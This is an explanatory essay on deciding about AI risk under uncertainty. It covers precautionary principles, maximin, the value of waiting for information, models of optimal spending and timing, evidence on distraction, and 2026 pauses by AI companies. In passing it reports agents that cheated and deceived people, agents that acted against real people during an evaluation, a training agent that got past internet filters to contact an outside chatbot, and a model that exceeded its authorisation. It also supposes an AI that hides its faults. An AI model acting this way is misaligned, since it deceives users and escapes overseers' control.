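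*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) sets out when an incomplete list of states favours the safer option. The decision-maker adds a residual state for everything she hasn't listed, gives it a weight, and assumes a minimum amount by which the safe option would do better in that state. She should play safe if the weight multiplied by that amount exceeds the risky option's advantage in the listed states. In the minister's table, for example, full speed beats a halt by 14.5 points when d is 0.5%. If the minister gives the residual state a weight of 5% and leaves the listed states at full weight, the halt would have to do more than 290 points better in the residual state to come out ahead (14.5 ÷ 0.05).

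She can't observe either number. People who think surprises favour caution usually argue that most surprises are unpleasant. This is plausible for a complicated machine that already works, such as an airliner, because a random change will usually make it worse. It's less obvious for research, which has also produced welcome surprises such as penicillin and X-rays.

### Two precautionary principles

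Many laws and treaties appeal to the precautionary principle, while few mention regret or ranges of credences. The principle has weak and strong forms. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A minister who accepts this can't dismiss Coxon's warning just because it is unproven, but she can still conclude that a temporary ban would cost too much.

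The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, states a strong form of the precautionary principle. It says that when an activity threatens harm, people should take precautions even if science hasn't fully established the causes and effects, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. The strong form makes uncertainty a reason to take precautions, whereas the weak form only rules it out as a reason not to.

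The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued against the strong form of the precautionary principle for more than twenty years. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that it "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, training a new AI model might lead to a catastrophe, but forbidding it might mean that nobody finds a treatment in time for the next pandemic. Someone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both the training and the ban.

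Sunstein suggests that people rarely notice this because they apply the principle to only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice harm from a new technology more readily than a benefit they never received. Many also assume that nature is kind and that danger comes mainly from human meddling. A supporter of the strong form could reply that the risks aren't equal and we should guard against the greater one. That seems right, but it requires comparing the risks, and the principle as written at Wingspread includes no method for doing so.

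### When should the worst case decide?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue precaution in 2006 by limiting when it applies. He adapted conditions that John Rawls had set for the use of maximin in his theory of justice:

- The people choosing have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little for what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
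- The other options could have results that they can't accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which rules out the mugger with magical powers. He gives the example of a choice between two offers. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

Human extinction is obviously unacceptable, and we arguably lack reliable probabilities for AI. The condition about gains is harder to meet. In the minister's table, benign AI is worth 110 points more than a halt, and few people would be indifferent to longer lives or an end to poverty. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) makes this objection to using maximin for AI, because removing the worst cases would also remove "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety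 and more". It adds that the argument is trivial if the condition about gains holds only when precautions cost next to nothing, since of course we should pay a dollar to prevent a possible catastrophe.

Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, answers that a sum of money can be huge and still not matter very much. Suppose that rich countries could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for some luxury goods. The goods might be worth a fortune, but we could reasonably care little about the delay. His answer would work for AI if a halt mainly delayed better films and cheaper software. It works less well if the halt delays medicines for people who will die in the meantime, because they lose something they need. A short delay to the most capable systems would meet Gardiner's conditions more easily than a permanent ban on all AI systems.

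*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, in reply to Gardiner, that our intuitions about environmental dangers fit a handful of different precautionary practices better than any single principle, and that it makes little sense to rank those practices from weak to strong. The same may well be true of AI. Testing a model before release, limiting its internet access and keeping a way to shut it down are all precautions, but they protect against different dangers, and nobody has to derive them from one rule.

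In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off, but he defends it against the common complaint that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would use it. That complaint assumes the person is ignoring known odds, whereas maximin is meant for cases where the odds are unknown. Some economists deny that anyone is ever in that position, since we can infer from people's choices the probabilities they seem to be using. Sunstein answers that he could do the same with his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strange noises, which wouldn't show that the dogs' probabilities are any good.

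Still, he thinks complete ignorance is rare. A regulator can often say that a risk lies between, for instance, 1% and 5%, and sometimes a range is enough to decide. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, she should adopt it even if she can't narrow the range.

For the harder cases, Sunstein recommends a rough comparison instead of a fixed rule. A regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is under one policy than under another, and how much she would give up to avoid it. He thinks she can often answer both questions without probabilities. If one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15, a regulator using maximin would choose the first, but that choice is sensible only if the step from −5 to −6 matters a great deal, for example because it is the difference between life and death.

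The minister has a strong reason to prefer safeguards to full speed, even though she can't say how likely the worst case is. Safeguards improve the worst case by 700 points and lower the best case by only 15. The choice between safeguards and a halt is closer. Halting improves the worst case by another 290 points but lowers the best case by 95. A minister who thought the worst case barely realistic might reasonably decide against halting.

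Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, together with many lesser but still very bad hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends everything it can on removing even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen. This is a serious objection to maximin as a general policy, but a weaker objection to cheap measures or to spending money on finding out which of the catastrophes are real.

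He concludes that it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that we may end up taking too many precautions, which is surprisingly relaxed for someone who has so often warned that precautions can also harm people. His conclusion also leaves open which measures count as strong and how anyone can tell when waiting is imprudent.

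### Paying to find out

In the minister's table, she chooses once for the whole decade, but a real government can change its mind unless it has done something it can't undo. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what the ability to change course is worth. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land. If the planners leave it alone this year, they can still develop it next year, but if they build on it, they can't get the wilderness back. A planner who only compares average costs and benefits will therefore build too readily whenever she could learn something useful by waiting.

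Suppose a company can build a powerful AI system that has a 90% chance of being safe and yielding 10 points, and a 10% chance of doing damage worth −100. (These figures are invented too.) Building it now has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

Never building it is worth 0, so if those were the only choices the company should give up. But suppose it can wait a year, at a cost of 1 point, for a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe. It would then build the system only if it was safe, and the expected value would be

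0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8.

A project that was not worth starting now is, because the company no longer has to accept the risk of the bad result to have a chance at the good one.

If the company learns nothing during the year, it should still not build, and waiting is worth −1, which is less than never building at all. This argument justifies a pause only if somebody uses the time to learn something that could change the decision.

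Real tests fall between these extremes. Suppose a test passes every safe system but catches a dangerous one with probability c. If the company builds whatever passes, the expected value of waiting is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − c) × 100 − 1 = 10c − 2.

The test is worth running if it catches more than one dangerous system in five, but c would be close to zero for any system that behaved well only during testing. A company that trusted a worthless test and built the system would end up with −2, worse than if it had never tested.

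Information is worth a lot to the minister as well. With the danger at 2%, her best choice by expected value was safeguards, at −3.7. If she could find out in advance which column of the table she was in, she would go at full speed unless AI was going to be dangerous, and halt if it was. The expected value would be

0.9 × 0 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × (−10) = 7.8.

The knowledge would be worth 11.5 points to her, more than the 10 points she would lose by halting. No research could give her all of that knowledge, but even a small part of it would justify substantial spending to study whether such systems can be controlled.

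The 1974 argument favours caution only about steps that are hard to reverse. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it the next day. It should want stronger evidence before letting anyone download the model's inner workings, because it can never recall the copies. A halt can also be hard to reverse, if research teams break up or a less careful rival takes the lead, and the minister would have to count that against halting.

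How much the minister can learn also depends on which work she stops. METR and AISI could study how agents behave under pressure only because companies had already built the agents. If a halt ended all work on advanced systems, researchers might know little more in five years than they do now, and she would face the same choice again after giving up the benefits of faster progress. If companies stopped training larger models but researchers kept testing the existing ones, she would lose some of those benefits but could still learn. However, the tests would cover weaker systems than the ones she fears, and someone would eventually have to decide whether the results still applied to the next model.

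## What does caution cost if the sceptics are right?

In the minister's table, a halt lost her 10 points if nobody was going to build human-level AI that decade, and 110 if it was going to arrive and be benign. If the timeline sceptics are right, the loss is the smaller one, because a halt mostly prevents something that wasn't going to happen anyway, and we lose what lesser systems would have done for us. If the danger sceptics are right, the loss is larger, because a halt could hold back cures for common diseases. Someone who calls human-level AI a fantasy can't also object that delaying it will lead to millions of deaths.

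### What critics think we would lose

Delaying superintelligence could mean deaths that it would have prevented. Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the worry about AI, points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

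Other critics fear that caution will concentrate power, though they disagree about who would gain it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors of *Nature* complained in 2023 that talk of doomsday lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, adds that people who call for laws to stop AI controlling society avoid asking how AI companies might control it. Bostrom worries more about governments. He argues that enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of surveillance and control, and that a pause that exempted national security would push AI work into the armed forces, where the public could see less of it.

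An essay in New Humanist warns that "fear can harden law into tyranny", because frightened democracies grant themselves emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Britain and the United States set up their institutes for testing AI models without passing laws, and the institutes may gain influence as fear grows. The EU's parliament did pass the AI Act, but the Act has no firm expiry dates to force lawmakers to reconsider it. This complaint about lawmaking is sensible, and an expiry date would answer much of it. So far, however, the EU has been loosening its rules. In July 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

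The most common complaint is that worrying about a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from present risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who wanted people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which argues that the people with most to lose from neglecting present risks live in poorer countries. In Kenya, for example, misinformation was doing damage before chatbots existed.

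### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the critics' argument that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now. The critics infer this from their claims that such talk attracts hype and investment to AI, lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

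Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear does. Executives also dominate policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy. As for politicians, in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025, but about two weeks later he also signed one on companion chatbots.

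These examples show that a government can deal with both kinds of harm, but they don't show how much more it would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a company worried about bias might spend money on cleaning its training data, which may do little to stop a future system from seeking power.

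The best experimental test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten by ChatGPT in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter.

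The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing those harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

One result did fit the distraction argument. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so some differences were likely to appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

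This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about deepfakes. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation. A person can worry more about two things at once, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a regulator has limited staff. Years of news coverage may also affect people differently from five headlines. Testing the claim about governments would require comparing what they spent and which laws they passed before and after the warnings spread, ideally with a similar country where the warnings got little coverage.

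Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings haven't led to sustained public action, whereas people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Lawmakers may respond differently. Salvaggio thinks people who warn of existential risk have been far better than sceptics at persuading lawmakers and journalists. He bases this on his experience of conferences and policy discussions, but Hoes and Gilardi didn't study lawmakers at all.

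### How much should we spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk.

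His model assumes a single danger at the end of ten years and ignores future generations. In the main version the risk is 1%, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. If g is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, then

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ᵍ.

Jones then calculates what share of GDP people should spend each year to make themselves as well off as possible.

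| Assumptions | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main version (1% risk) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

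However, the percentages in the March 2025 version of the paper look too high on his own figures. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of benefit but only one year of cost. If we count all ten years of cost and keep his other assumptions, no spending is worthwhile until the risk is above about 2%.

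That would suit the sceptics, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the money achieves very little. In Jones's main version, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in nine million. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that the same sum would lower it by at least one in 100,000. Among 340 million Americans, a reduction of one in 100,000 would save 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion by Jones's standard. A modest research budget could therefore be well worth its cost even if spending a tenth of GDP would not be. Nobody has measured how well such research works, so the right amount to spend is still largely a guess.

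### How long is it worth waiting?

Caution may delay the benefits of AI as well as cost money. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would bring very fast economic growth but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. A person whose satisfaction rises fairly steadily with wealth should accept a risk of up to 33%. Someone who gets less out of each extra dollar should accept 2% at most. But if AI also halved death rates, even that more cautious person should accept about 25%, because she would stand to gain a longer life as well as more wealth.

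Bostrom's model takes this further. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

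Waiting can be better than launching immediately if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the wait that maximises life expectancy in different cases, of which these are a selection:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 1% risk at the start | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
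| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Bostrom also considers a version in which researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In that version, he generally favours building the system quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

A danger sceptic who puts the risk at 1% could use the table to argue against almost any delay. But the table counts only the interests of people alive today, and Bostrom stresses that other factors matter to an overall judgement. The table also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, which most of us would find monstrous. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

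About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many of the eight billion people now alive. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would therefore refuse to wait, while someone who puts it at 10% would wait if a year of research could remove a twelfth of it. This rough sum overstates the deaths caused by delay, because new medicines would take years to reach everyone. A timeline sceptic would put the number lower still, because they don't expect superintelligence to provide those medicines soon.

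### Which precautions keep their value?

Someone who doubts that human-level AI is coming soon can still support a precaution that is useful for other reasons. The table shows what we would gain and lose from each measure if human-level AI never came.

| Precaution | What we keep | What we lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | More reliable AI agents | Work that applies only to superintelligence |
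| Incident reporting | A record of faults in ordinary systems | Staff time and some trade secrets |
| Outside evaluation | Warnings about faults and misuse | Tests for abilities that no model will have |
| Cyber defence | Protection from human criminals | Very little |
| A long worldwide halt | Time to adapt to existing AI | Better software and tools for research, plus the cost of enforcement |

The agents that cheated and deceived people in July 2026 were far below superintelligence, and anyone who wants to sell agents to a bank has to prevent such behaviour. Cyber defence is an even easier choice, since a hospital needs protection from hackers whether or not the hackers use AI. Outside evaluation has its own dangers, though, as AISI was running such an evaluation when its agents began to act against real people.

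A long halt to AI development is the hardest measure to justify to someone who doesn't expect human-level AI. Bostrom also lists several ways it could defeat its own purpose. Work might move to less careful countries, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. If computers kept improving during the halt, the first systems built after it could advance dangerously fast. And if a halt came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to stop later when they needed to. A short pause limited to the largest training runs would avoid some of these problems.

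### Preparing for harm, or preventing it

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harms and adapt to them instead of trying to predict and prevent them all. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that companies, institutions and governments have many chances to step in at that stage. They also distrust prediction, because many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, which by their account hasn't happened, while hardly anyone foresaw that chatbots would feed some users' delusions. They think AI doesn't look especially hard to control, even if its goals aren't quite what we want. In their original essay, they also argued that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies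 failed.

This approach wastes little if the sceptics are right, because vaccine factories and backup systems for power stations are worth having anyway. It also suits dangers that vary in size, since people can learn from small cases before they face a large one.

The obvious reply is that we might get only one attempt at superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues argue. Lessons from small failures may not help with a system clever enough to hide its faults until it can defeat us. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying on resilience depends partly on their being right to reject this picture of superintelligence. The attack on Hugging Face is also awkward for their focus on deployment, because it happened during testing. On the related risk of misuse, Jones says the world got through the Cold War without anyone pushing the red button, and asks Gilson whether that could last if eight billion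 people had one.

Governments can do much of both. A ministry that pays for better cyber defences can also require tests of AI models before release. The two approaches conflict mainly over measures such as letting anyone download a powerful model, which would give better tools to attackers as well as defenders.

### Two companies that stopped

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI went two weeks without the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks,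 paused its riskier training environments.

Neither company appears to have published what the pauses cost. The August pause stopped training but not sales, which The Business Times reported that month were bringing in revenue for OpenAI at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion a fortnight. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September. Any delay to those models was therefore probably short, although the pauses may have delayed later ones for longer.

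It is also unclear how much the pauses improved safety. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet filters and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with outside tools. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

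On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Customers lose out by having to wait for a better model. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a faulty product, so OpenAI would have had reason to hold it back even if the risk of extinction were zero.

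Each company made these decisions alone and could reverse them the next day. A slowdown across the industry would need rivals to trust one another, and CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks such an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties. We can learn little about what it would cost to enforce one for ten years from a few weeks without some training runs.
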